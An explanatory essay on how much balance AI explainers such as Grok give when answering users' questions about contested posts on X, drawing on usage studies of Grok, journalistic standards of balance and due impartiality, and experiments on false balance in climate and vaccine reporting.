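# What balance should an AI explanation of a contested post provide?

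## What is an AI explanation of a contested post, and who asks for one?

An AI explanation of a contested post is a short answer that an AI system writes when a user asks about a social media post. A post is contested if a substantial number of people dispute its claims or conclusions. The system, called an AI explainer, may explain the post, give context or check whether the post is true. A prominent example is Grok, a chatbot made by the company xAI that works inside the social platform X, formerly Twitter.

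Tens of thousands of X users ask Grok to fact-check something every day, according to *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026). In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its competitor Perplexity between February and September 2025. The news site Indicator reported that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

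An answer to such a message should report what the evidence shows. It should also be fair to people who disagree, whether about the facts or about what should happen. Balance is a question of how much room and weight each position deserves, and journalists were arguing about it long before AI systems began replying to posts.

### How a request becomes an answer

A user on X can reply to a post with "@grok" and a question, and Grok answers publicly in the thread. This option was new in March 2025, when heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* described people trying it out. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) also describes an explain button at the top right of each post, which opens a chat window on the user's own screen.

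The system receives different input depending on whether a user presses the explain button or tags the bot. xAI published its instructions for both routes in May 2025, and Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces the English text. When a user pressed the button, the system received the post's address and an instruction to explain the post in a set number of short bullet points, with relevant background and evidence. When a user tagged the bot, the system first produced an analysis of the post. It then received that analysis with the user's question and had to write a reply of no more than 750 characters, or roughly 120 words. It was instructed to treat the analysis as a first-pass internet search and to express uncertainty where it was unsure. The wording may well have changed since. xAI, whose GitHub page now carries the name SpaceXAI, keeps a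 public repository of its prompts for the bot.

According to X's help page, Grok also decides whether to search public X posts and the web before it answers, so two people who ask about the same post may get answers based on different material. Earlier posts in the thread can also affect the answer. In July 2025 the Grok account attributed a fault in the bot's behaviour to an instruction that had made it follow previous posts in a thread too closely (quoted in Willison, 2025).

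*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected 47,899 messages from January and February 2026 in which users tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". The median answer arrived in 59 seconds. Of the answers, 30.4% linked to a source or identified one by name, 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and the rest gave only a verdict. Among the posts that got an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. The mixed share is the least reliable of these figures because the AI model Claude sorted the answers, and it labelled them as mixed more often than either of the two people who checked 100 of them.

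Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that tagged it in autumn 2025. Wack and Warren note that only paying subscribers now receive replies at busy times.

### How it differs from an article or a private chat

An AI explanation has only a few sentences, while a news article about a disputed policy has room to quote supporters and critics and describe the evidence at some length. In the AI explanation, each sentence about one position leaves less room for others, and a single caveat can take up a tenth of the reply.

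The AI explainer also starts from a post whose author has already picked the facts, the comparison and the tone, whereas a journalist chooses the subject and the angle. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 79.8% of requests to Grok were replies within existing threads. The user's question may be no longer than "is this true?", so if the post makes several claims, the AI explainer has to work out which of them "this" refers to.

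In a private chat, one person reads the answer and can dispute it or ask for more. When an AI replies under a post, the post's author, the person who asked and people on both sides of the argument can all read the same text. Mei and colleagues describe threads in which Grok's answer agreed with one user and the others then treated the bot as an adversary.

Corrections from a bot may provoke fewer personal attacks than corrections from a person. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 corrections on five heated topics, half made through Grok and half written by users themselves. Within 24 hours, 72% of the users' own corrections had drawn personal attacks, compared with none of those made through Grok. The comparison was observational, so the people who called on Grok may have been in calmer arguments to begin with. The absence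 of attacks also doesn't mean that opponents accepted the correction.

The explanation is public, but usually few people see it. Half of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, whereas the posts that opened those threads had a median of 39,304. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views per reply and concluded that the person who asked is the main reader. Neither team could see who the viewers were, so we don't know how often opponents read a given reply.

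However, for most contested posts, the AI explanation is either the first check to appear in the thread or the only one. X also runs Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write and rate short corrections that can appear beneath a post. Only 3.3% of the posts that users questioned in Wack and Warren's final sample displayed a note. Notes are also slow. For 85.7% of the posts in Bobek and colleagues' data that eventually displayed a note, a user had called on Grok before the note appeared.

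### What people ask for

Two large studies have classified the requests. Mei and colleagues collected 41,735 English-language exchanges with Grok between 15 August and 17 November 2025, sampling 500 a day in proportion to normal hourly use. Four of the researchers read samples and agreed on ten kinds of use plus an "other" category. The team then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to label every exchange, allowing more than one label for each. Information seeking was the most common use, at 51% of exchanges, followed by fact-checking at 21.7%. Users asked Grok to support their own argument in 18.9% of exchanges, argued with Grok itself in 13.5%, and asked for opinions and advice in 12.8%.

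The same team also assigned Grok exactly one of ten roles in each conversation. In the role of "truth arbiter", which covered 11.2% of conversations, users treat Grok as able to settle a dispute among several of them. A verdict suits some of these disputes, such as whether an image is AI-generated, better than others, such as how far colonialism harmed Africans. Grok served as an "advocate" for one user's side in 19.4% of conversations and as an "adversary" in 12.2%. Together these three roles account for 42.8% of conversations, so an AI explainer on X often deals with contested claims.

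Requests for opinions and advice make up 12.8% of uses, but the matching role of "advisor" covers only 0.6% of exchanges. Part of this gap must come from the counting rules, which allowed an exchange to have several uses but only one role. If a user asks for Grok's opinion during a quarrel, the exchange may count as both an opinion request and a quarrel by use, but only as a quarrel by role.

The AI labels are reasonably sound. Their agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), was 0.70 for uses and 0.76 for roles. However, the researchers noticed that Gemini sometimes mislabeled debates with Grok as information seeking or fact-checking, which would make those two shares somewhat too high.

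Bobek and colleagues studied an earlier period and included all languages. They sampled 169,137 pairs of requests and replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, the first twelve weeks of public tagging, and used Google's Gemma 3 model to assign each request one of nine purposes. Requests for information made up 36.6% and verification 17.8%. Debate, which includes questions such as "Who is right?", made up 12.5%. Requests to explain, summarise or translate a particular piece of content made up only 4.4%. Few people explicitly ask for an explanation of a post; more often they ask for a fact or a verdict, and the explanation comes with it.

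In both studies, information ranks first and checking second. Politics is prominent in both, accounting for 38.0% of exchanges in the earlier study and 37% of conversations in the later one. The two sets of percentages do not match exactly, as expected given the different labels, languages and months.

Most people who ask are ordinary, established users. Half of the accounts that Mei and colleagues examined had 184 followers or fewer, and more than three quarters had posted at least 1,000 times. Users whose profiles signalled a political identity were among the most likely to use Grok as an advocate. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users asked only once, but they studied a sample of Grok's replies, so some of those users probably asked again outside the sample. Users who appeared more than once used Grok for debate more often than the rest did (18.6% of their requests, against 10.3%)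 and for verification less often.

Some users also ask without wanting an answer. Wack and Warren had Claude judge whether each request was sincere, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question at all. Some users tag the bot to mock the person who posted, and an AI explainer that treats every "is this true?" as sincere will sometimes help them do it.

### Balance, neutrality and accuracy

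The 2025 instructions that Volcengine reproduces told Grok to be "balanced and neutral" when replying to users who tagged it, and X's help page lists "balanced answers" among its aims for the bot. Neither text defines these words, which people use in several senses.

Balance is how an explanation divides attention and weight among competing positions. Attention means the space each position gets and the order in which they appear, and weight means how well supported the explanation makes each position look. Every explanation therefore has some balance, good or bad, and an even split is only one possibility.

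Neutrality means not favouring one side of a dispute, but people test for it differently. One person may count the words given to each side, while another may check whether the explanation applied the same standard of evidence to both. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other, so anyone who calls it neutral needs to say which test they used.

An explanation is accurate when its statements match the evidence. An accurate explanation can still be poorly balanced, because a writer can pick only the true facts that help one side.

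Observation or records could in principle show an empirical claim to be true or false, as with "the library closed in 2019". A value claim is about what is good or fair, or what ought to be done, such as "the town should prioritize its library over its roads".

### An invented example

One example will serve throughout. The post, the council and all the figures are invented. A city council has set a 20 mph speed limit on some of its streets, and a resident writes:

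> Injuries went UP after the council's 20 mph zone. They knew it would fail and hid the report. Drivers are being punished for nothing. Scrap it.

Another user tags an AI explainer under the post and asks whether the post is true. The record below is stipulated to be correct and complete, so any dispute over an explanation of the post is about how the explanation handles the facts.

| Where | Injuries in the year before | Injuries in the year after |
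|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 500 | 510 |
| Streets in the 20 mph zone | 60 | 48 |
| Similar streets outside the zone | 60 | 57 |

Researchers have evaluated three similar schemes elsewhere. Two evaluations found fewer injuries and one found no change. Before the zone began, the council published its forecast that injuries would fall. Residents are split on the zone.

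## Why do journalists give both sides, and when should they not?

In journalism, balance usually means reporting both sides of a dispute without favouring either. In an often-quoted 1989 definition, the American media scholar Robert Entman wrote that reporters must "present the views of legitimate spokespersons of the conflicting sides in any significant dispute" and give the sides roughly equal attention. Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, cites both this definition and a later one by the philosopher Carrie Figdor, who describes balance as both a method (the reporter presents both sides) and the norm of fair treatment that prescribes the method.

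Under Entman's definition, reporters have to judge which disputes are significant and which spokespersons are legitimate before they give each side equal attention.

Giving both sides became a journalistic practice about a century ago. For most of the nineteenth century, American newspapers typically had ties to a political party and drew no firm line between reporting and comment. According to *News Journalism and the Principles of Objectivity* (Jagannathan and Ence Morse, 2026), they had begun to distance themselves from the parties by the early twentieth century. In 1920, the writer Walter Lippmann urged reporters to adopt the detachment of scientists. Quoting both sides was a way to show that detachment.

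### Reasons for the practice

Journalists give both sides partly out of fairness to the people in the dispute, who may reasonably want their case heard, especially when someone accuses them. Balance may also help readers weigh the arguments and reach their own conclusions.

Another reason is self-protection. A reporter who has quoted both sides can answer a charge of bias by pointing to the quotes. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman called this kind of routine a "strategic ritual" in 1972. Terzian recounts a case from the 2019 British election, when the Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. The BBC's fact-checking service had concluded that this was untrue, but the BBC's main television bulletin presented the claim by Boris Johnson, the Conservative leader, alongside a rebuttal by his Labour opponent, without telling viewers the conclusion. The researchers who studied the coverage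 suspected that editors were afraid of looking partial.

Broadcasters also want audiences to trust them. In *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025), Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasting, gives trust as a reason for its impartiality rules. It cites its own research, which found that audiences trust broadcast news to be accurate more than they trust other sources. That research doesn't show that impartiality causes the trust.

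Reporters can also be wrong. Few are experts in what they cover, so a reporter who cannot tell which of two scientists is right may do better to quote both than to guess. But quoting both can also replace checking that the reporter could have done, because a balanced report only has to be accurate about who said what. Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, who study science communication, described balance in 1992 as a "surrogate for validity checks".

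Deadlines make it tempting to give both sides. Rietdijk and Archer (2021), in *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping*, cite an account of the BBC's online newsroom in 2005, where journalists had five minutes after a story broke to publish a one-line version, write four paragraphs and do the checking.

A report of this kind on the invented 20 mph zone might read: "Critics say injuries rose after the zone began. Supporters say they fell." Both sentences could be accurate, but the reader would not learn that the critics were counting injuries across the whole city and the supporters only those on streets in the zone.

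### Equal time, equal respect, proportionate weight and fair procedure

People who ask for balance may want different things. Equal time, which gives each side the same number of minutes or words, is the simplest to measure.

Equal respect concerns tone. A reporter describes each position in terms its holders would recognise and doesn't mock them, even if the report concludes that they are mistaken.

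Proportionate weight means giving a position as much room and credence as its support deserves, but support can mean either evidence or followers. Half a town may believe something that has hardly any evidence, so a reporter has to decide whether the story is about what people think or what is true.

A reporter following a fair procedure applies the same tests to everyone, though the resulting story can still be one-sided. If the resident has to say which streets a figure covers, so does the council.

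A reply to a single sentence can meet some of these standards and not others. The resident wrote that the council knew the zone would fail and hid the report, but the council had published a forecast that injuries would fall. An AI could check the resident's claim as strictly as it would check one from the council, then politely state what the council had published. The resident would get equal respect and fair procedure, but not equal time, because nothing in the record supports the claim.

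### What "due" adds to impartiality

British law has long required broadcasters to be impartial, but it does not equate impartiality with equal time. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* required the regulator's rules to indicate that due impartiality does not demand "absolute neutrality on every issue" or detachment from fundamental democratic principles.

Ofcom now defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". A broadcaster therefore need not divide time equally or include every argument. Ofcom wrote in a 2023 letter to the Daily Telegraph that due impartiality is not "a mathematical construct". The standard also depends on the type of programme and what the audience expects, so a historical drama has more freedom than a documentary on a current controversy.

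The related idea of due weight applies to the views themselves. The version of Ofcom's *Section five* in force until April 2024 required broadcasters covering major political controversies to include "an appropriately wide range of significant views", give them due weight, and not misrepresent views or facts. Ofcom sets no formula for the weight and leaves the method to editors.

Under the more practical 2025 guidance, broadcasters don't have to provide an alternative viewpoint in every news story, but they should put statistics in context and take care before making unequivocal statements about contentious issues, including statistical findings. If a story criticises a person or organisation, they should consider whether to reflect that party's view proportionately. They can also meet the requirement by having a presenter challenge what a guest says, without inviting a second guest.

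People can disagree about what such a flexible standard requires. Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC, apparently thought that a critical film about Donald Trump called for an "equally aggressive" one about Kamala Harris. The magazine Prospect, in *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump*, called this a bizarre idea of equivalence. It thought the amount of scrutiny should depend on what each candidate had done.

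Ofcom's reading of the rules is also in dispute. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, reports that an MP asked Ofcom's chair in October 2026 whether the regulator was too lenient with the channel GB News. The chair replied that he would encourage two of its critics to set up a left-wing version. His answer implies that balance comes from the market as a whole, but Ofcom's rules require each service to provide it.

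### Balance against reliability

The word "appropriate" doesn't settle what to do when nearly all the evidence is on one side. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes an answer for science reporting that starts from two principles journalists already hold.

Gerken describes two principles of reporting. Under Balanced Reporting, journalists should, whenever feasible, report opposing hypotheses without presenting any of them in a way that makes audiences more likely to accept it. Under Reliable Reporting, they should, whenever feasible, report the hypotheses with the most reliable basis and avoid those without one. The principles conflict when a well-tested hypothesis has a rival with no good evidence, because a journalist cannot both treat the two as equals and leave the rival out.

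Gerken rejects both abandoning balance in science reporting and always putting reliability first when the two conflict, because Reliable Reporting also has a fault. A ban on everything that lacks a reliable basis would keep the public from hearing about new hypotheses that scientists prize but nobody has tested yet, and about unlikely explanations that scientists investigate in order to rule them out. It would also exclude important questions that people in a minority group may see but lack the means to gather evidence on.

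Balanced Reporting can mislead readers by giving a well-supported claim and an unsupported one equal weight. Most readers cannot assess scientific evidence for themselves, so they may mistake a social controversy for a scientific one.

Gerken revises both principles by looking at why people value scientific testimony. Scientific justification is generally more reliable than other kinds. It also comes in degrees, and scientists can normally put it into words. A reporter can therefore tell readers how strong the case for each hypothesis is and what it consists of. Under the revised Reliable Reporting, reporters favour the most reliable hypotheses by giving readers this information. Under the revised Balanced Reporting, which Gerken calls Epistemically Balanced Reporting, they present opposing hypotheses so as to reflect the nature and strength of the justification for each, or the lack of any.

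The conflict disappears because a reporter following either principle would now give the same information. A reporter may include a weak hypothesis, as long as they make its weakness clear, but doesn't have to. For example, a story about plate tectonics can leave out the claim that the Earth is flat.

Gerken proposes that journalists report that most experts agree and also explain why. For instance, they might say that a randomised trial supports a treatment and explain plainly why such trials are good evidence. This takes space, though perhaps less than one would think. Gerken's example is a short 2019 CNN story on the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. It describes a large new study, quotes an expert on 17 earlier ones in seven countries, and reports that the 1998 paper behind the scare covered 12 children and that its author had altered or misrepresented information about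 them.

Gerken admits that reporters may not understand the evidence well enough to explain it, that the format may have no room for it, and that editors may prefer a surprising finding to a careful one. When the reasons won't fit, Gerken would often put reliability first. Gerken also admits that readers with strong prior views may find fault with any justification they dislike. Nobody had tested the revised principles directly when Gerken proposed them, although related experiments suggested that people respond to explanations and data.

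The principles also apply only to hypotheses. They would help a reporter deal with the claim that the 20 mph zone caused more injuries, but not with the demand to scrap the zone, which depends partly on how much people mind slower journeys.

### How balance misleads, and who is to blame

Gerken asks what reporters should do, while Terzian asks how it affects a listener's thinking when reporters do the wrong thing, and who is to blame for that effect.

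The main example is from 2018, when BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate a climate change denier, Philip Foster, on the question "Is climate change real?" Read refused, and the programme went ahead with another guest. Terzian imagines a listener who hears the debate. Because the broadcaster presents the question as controversial, the listener accepts that a controversy exists and infers from this that the evidence hasn't settled the question.

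The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey named this pattern bothsiderism, and it isn't always a mistake. Suppose you ask two art historians whether an unsigned painting is by a famous artist, and they disagree. If you have no reason to trust one more than the other, you should suspend judgement. Now suppose you read about such a disagreement in a newspaper, and the reporter has left out that one of the historians used a method that nearly all other art historians reject. The same reasoning would then mislead you, and you couldn't tell from the article.

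Terzian explains this through higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good the evidence on a question is. An invitation from a respected broadcaster is a sign that the guest is credible, and a debate it stages between two credible guests is a sign that the evidence is divided. Both signs are hard to cancel. Even if an opponent rebuts Foster's arguments on air, the BBC's invitation still suggests that Foster is credible.

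So although the listener commits the fallacy, it may be the rational response to the information available. Terzian therefore puts most of the blame on the broadcaster, which chose the format freely and could foresee the inference. Audiences assume that a news organisation has a reason for reporting a dispute, and they naturally guess that the dispute is real. Terzian accuses the BBC of recklessness or negligence, not deliberate deception, because it had many chances to reconsider the practice. Terzian explains how a sensible listener could go wrong, but only experiments can show how often that happens.

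False balance can occur without a debate. Rietdijk and Archer describe three forms of it: a dissenting expert gets as much attention as the scientific consensus, a non-expert appears opposite an expert, or a reporter answers evidence with an irrelevant fact, such as one cold winter in response to a report on global warming. The citywide figure in the invented post comes close to the third form because it combines a rise outside the zone, from 440 to 462, with a fall inside it.

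### Objectivity as a rule of thumb

Jagannathan and Washington Post reporter Ence Morse think the problem goes beyond balance. They argue that journalism exists to inform citizens and hold powerful people to account, and that objectivity is worth pursuing only as far as it serves those aims.

They divide objectivity into three principles and argue that each one defeats these goals if reporters treat it as a requirement. The first, "just the facts", means avoiding interpretation, which pushes reporters towards press releases and official statements because these look like plain fact. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, reporters regularly repeated official advice against wearing masks without scrutinising it enough. The second, positional neutrality, means not favouring one side in a political debate. They cite a New York Times story on Trump's first impeachment that used the phrase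 "both sides" four times and mostly avoided the underlying facts. The third, dispassionate rhetoric, means avoiding emotive language, which leads reporters to copy police phrases such as "officer-involved shooting" that obscure who shot whom.

Jagannathan and Ence Morse would keep these principles as rules of thumb and set them aside when they get in the way of informing the public. Reporters still shouldn't become activists, because a reporter who set out to fight extremists, for instance, might go easy on the extremists' opponents and leave out things readers need to know. In a debate on public health insurance, a reporter should check each camp's claims about costs and quality, show how those claims connect to the values behind them, and leave the choice to citizens.

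Defenders of objectivity reply that the rules exist to restrain reporters' own politics. Jagannathan and Ence Morse answer that no choice of words or order of facts is neutral, so reporters need good judgement anyway, and that a claim to objectivity can conceal bias. They are right that rules can't replace judgement, but reporters wouldn't necessarily be less biased if they could decide for themselves when the rules apply.

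### The case for balance

The masks example can also support balance. The officials were the experts, and a reporter who had looked for a second opinion might have served readers better than one who trusted them. But readers needed someone to ask what the advice was based on, which Gerken's revised principles also require. Expert error is a good reason to listen to dissenters and examine their evidence, but a much weaker reason to give them equal time.

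Whoever decides which views are legitimate can also shut people out, and may do it without noticing. The journalist Wesley Lowery has argued that white reporters and their mostly white bosses have almost always decided what counts as objective truth in American newsrooms. Giving both sides doesn't solve this, because somebody still picks the sides, and critics complain that a two-sided format excludes groups that politicians already ignore. Relying on experts can exclude people too. Rietdijk and Archer note that reporters may create a "false imbalance" if they present a question involving value judgements as one that only experts can discuss.

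In *The journalists' trilemma*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen writes that journalists want to report the truth, speak with moral clarity and serve the whole public. Nielsen doubts that they can fully do all three at once, and sees a drawback in every option. The BBC and Reuters try to report the truth to everyone, so they can seem obtuse about divisive moral questions. An outlet that speaks more bluntly may lose the people it criticises. In the survey Nielsen cites, only 13% of Americans on the political right said they trusted most news most of the time.

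### Which reasons apply to an AI explainer

An AI system that replies in public should be as fair to the people in a dispute as a journalist would be. The resident has accused the council of hiding something, so a reporter would phone the council for a response. An AI explainer has to answer within a minute or so, but it can look for what the council has already published.

The company that runs the AI system may well prefer two-sided answers to protect itself, since it has customers of every political persuasion and good reason to fear charges of bias. But the company's self-protection gives the person who asked no reason to want a two-sided answer.

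Lack of time is a weaker excuse for an AI than it was for the BBC's online journalists, because an AI can search and read several sources in seconds. Sometimes the search will find nothing, particularly if the claim is new or local. Quoting both sides would then hide that nobody has checked the claim.

The risk of error matters more for an AI explainer than for a reporter. An editor can catch a reporter's mistake before publication, and rival outlets may correct it afterwards. No editor reads each of Grok's replies, and it can repeat the same misjudgement in thousands of them. This is a strong reason for the system to make clear how sure it is and why. It doesn't justify giving both sides equal time, because a habit of treating them equally on every question would be repeated just as widely.

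The worry about power is also greater when an AI explains posts. Nielsen points out that each news organisation makes its own trade-offs, so nobody chooses for journalism as a whole and readers can compare the results. On X, one company writes the instructions for every reply Grok gives. If Terzian's test for blame applies here, that company bears most of the responsibility for a misleading format, because it chooses the format and can foresee how people will read it.

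Part of Terzian's argument applies less well to an AI explainer. The BBC lent Foster credibility by inviting him, whereas the author of a contested post has already published it without the explainer's help. The explainer also can't leave out a weak claim, as a reporter can with the flat Earth, because the user asked about it. But it can still give the false impression that the evidence is divided.

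The British rules for broadcasters don't bind AI explainers. Ofcom is extending similar standards to written text and social media posts, but its July 2026 consultation draft, the *BBC Online Material Code* (2026), covers only the BBC. Broadcasters can also achieve due impartiality over a series of linked programmes, so that one programme makes up for what another leaves out. That would be hard to apply to AI explainers anyway, because someone who asks Grok a single question sees only one short reply, so each reply has to be fair on its own.

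## Does equal treatment mislead readers about scientific evidence?

False balance means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Critics have found it most often in news about climate change and vaccines. Some researchers have read large samples of articles to see how often it occurs. Others have run experiments in which people read a balanced article and then answer questions about what experts think.

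### How newspapers covered the causes of climate change

The best-known count is in Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004). They searched four leading American newspapers (the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post) for "global warming" and found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002. They left out editorials, opinion pieces and letters, and drew a random sample of 636.

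Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. In 52.65% of them, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained the warming. Another 35.29% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, 5.88% presented only the human contribution, and the remaining 6.18% emphasised doubts about it.

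Boykoff and Boykoff compared this coverage with the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. They thought the stories that mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution came closest to the science. They objected to stories such as one in the Los Angeles Times in 1992, which reported that some scientists believed carbon dioxide from human activity was overheating the planet, and then that sceptics saw no evidence of warming beyond natural variation. Readers could not tell from this story how many scientists held each view.

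At first, in 1988 and 1989, most stories emphasised the human contribution. That changed in 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople became prominent in the news. Around the same time, government officials replaced scientists as the sources reporters cited most.

The comparison with the IPCC is weaker for the early years. Boykoff and Boykoff cite its 1996 report for the conclusion that humans had a "discernible" effect on the climate, so a reporter had a better excuse for treating the causes as unsettled in 1991 than in 2001.

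Researchers kept citing these figures as evidence of a continuing problem long after 2002. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, checked whether the problem still existed. The team, which included one of the original authors, coded 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They set aside 2,194 that took no discernible position on the causes of climate change. Of the remaining 2,662, 2,397 (90%) matched the scientific consensus that humans are the main cause. Another 150 (5.6%) gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 113 (4.2%) played down the human contribution or denied that the climate was changing. The other two articles attributed climate change to humans alone.

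The share of articles that matched the consensus varied by year and by newspaper. It was lowest in 2010, at 82%, soon after hackers released climate scientists' emails, and highest in 2015, at 96%. It was 97% at the Toronto Star but only 71% at another Canadian paper, the National Post, where a further 20% of articles played down human causes.

The earlier figure of 53% and the later figure of under 6% are not directly comparable. The later study covers more countries, leaves out the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal, and includes letters and editorials, whose writers never had to give both sides. However, the New York Times and the Washington Post appear in both studies, and in the later one only about 6% of their relevant articles gave the two kinds of cause equal weight. The different mix of articles probably can't account for a drop that large.

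McAllister and colleagues also defined accurate coverage fairly broadly. One of their examples, a report on a senator's plans for a climate bill, takes human-caused warming for granted and says little about the evidence. So although readers of these newspapers seldom saw a false debate about the causes of warming, they may not often have seen the science explained.

We can't tell from the count why coverage changed. Editors may have adopted new policies, or sceptics may have moved on to other arguments. McAllister and colleagues warn that opponents of climate action have turned from denying human causes towards undermining particular policies, which their categories would not capture. They also looked only at newspapers, so the improvement may not extend to television or social media.

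Counts on other topics also need careful reading. The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013) quotes figures from Christopher Clarke's study of newspaper articles on the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Between 1998 and 2006, 60% of the British articles and 49% of the American ones were "balanced". But Clarke's definition included articles that mentioned neither side's view, which can't have presented a false debate.

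### What a balanced article does to readers

Counting articles can't show whether anyone is misled, so Clarke and Graham Dixon ran experiments. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), they randomly assigned 320 undergraduates to read one of four articles. One contained claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one only claims for it, one only claims against it, and one had nothing to do with health. Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe, more likely to think that experts were uncertain, and less likely to say that they would vaccinate their future children.

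Dixon and Clarke ran a similar experiment with 327 people for *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013). Readers of the balanced article were again less sure that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided. The statistical analysis suggested that readers became less certain because they thought the experts disagreed. Terzian attributes the same inference to listeners who hear a broadcaster stage a debate about climate change.

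The effect seems to be modest. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) assumed an effect of d = 0.34, based on Dixon and Clarke's work with the undergraduates, when they planned the first experiment in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. The measure d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

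Dixon and Clarke's participants had little information beyond the article, so they could reasonably conclude that the experts disagreed. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, ran a harder test by telling people exactly how the experts were divided.

Koehler first ran three studies using film reviews, with roughly 180 to 280 people in each. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated each film's overall score on a website that combines reviews. The critics had mostly praised five of the films and disagreed about the other five. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and they knew that Koehler had picked the extremes.

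In all three studies, people who read these excerpts separated the good films from the mediocre ones less clearly than people who saw only the counts (d = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59). The largest difference came from the study in which participants had to rate each excerpt first, so they must have paid attention to it. The shifts in raw scores were small. In the first study, people who read the excerpts gave the good films an average of 88.4 out of 100, while the others gave them 90.0.

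In the last study, Koehler showed 393 people a statement and the percentages by which a panel of leading economists had voted on it. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Other statements, such as one about the minimum wage, had divided the panel. Participants who also read a comment from each side thought the economists agreed less, mainly on the statements where nearly all of them agreed. These participants also distinguished less between united and divided panels when judging whether there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Putting the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to how much agreement people perceived.

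Koehler offers several possible explanations. People may not take into account that the dissenter was chosen for dissenting. They may see one expert on each side and imagine two camps of similar size, or the conflict itself may make them feel less sure. The studies were not designed to test which of these explanations is right.

The experiments also avoided contentious subjects, since few participants would have cared much about surge pricing for taxis. Koehler compared the count alone with the count plus comments, but nobody read the comments without the count. The count may therefore have corrected much of the false impression without removing all of it.

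Another team has since found the same pattern in a different field. In *Not every story has two sides*, Han, Snook and Day (2024) asked 254 people about minimisation, an interrogation tactic in which police play down the seriousness of an offence. The researchers told some participants that experts largely agreed about the tactic and told others that they did not. Reading two opposing arguments made participants think the experts agreed less, especially when agreement was high.

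But some experiments have given mixed results. Koehler describes one from 2004 in which Corbett and Durfee tested two additions to a newspaper article about a scientific finding. Mentioning studies with opposite results changed readers' views of how certain the science was, but quoting a scientist who disagreed had no reliable effect. In 2012 Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of conflicting articles, which made the science seem more uncertain on one topic and less uncertain on another.

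### Does it help to say where the evidence lies?

In 2005, Sharon Dunwoody, who had criticised the use of balance as a substitute for checking claims, proposed an alternative called weight-of-evidence reporting. Reporters find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell the audience. They can still describe the opposing views, and they don't have to decide for themselves what is true.

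*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested this with 714 American adults. Four of the five groups read a mock news article in which climate scientists presented evidence for human-caused warming and contrarian scientists then rejected it. Before the article, one group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Another read a warning about false balance, which explained how the tobacco industry had staged debates to confuse the public. A third read both. Everyone then estimated how many climate scientists agree.

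| What the group read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| Balanced article only | 63.5% |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% |
| Consensus statement, then article | 86.1% |
| Consensus statement and warning, then article | 83.9% |

The balanced article lowered the estimate by 5.4 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. This effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The article had no significant effect on whether people accepted human-caused warming or supported climate policies.

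The estimate was 22.6 points higher when participants read the consensus statement as well as the article than when they read the article alone. Some of this difference may be recall, because participants had just read the figure of 97%. The statement's effect on their own acceptance of human-caused warming was much smaller and not statistically significant. Everyone who read the statement also read the balanced article, so we can't tell how much higher their estimates would have been without the article.

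Cook and colleagues put the statement first, which an AI explainer usually can't do because the user has read the post before asking about it. Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When fairness is flawed*, put the statement after the contrarian views. In three experiments, they showed people contrarian views on climate change, either alone or paired with the consensus view. Both versions made participants perceive less agreement among experts, whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. Participants who then read a statement of what most experts think showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), Imundo and Rapp recommend such statements partly because journalists can use them without excluding fringe voices.

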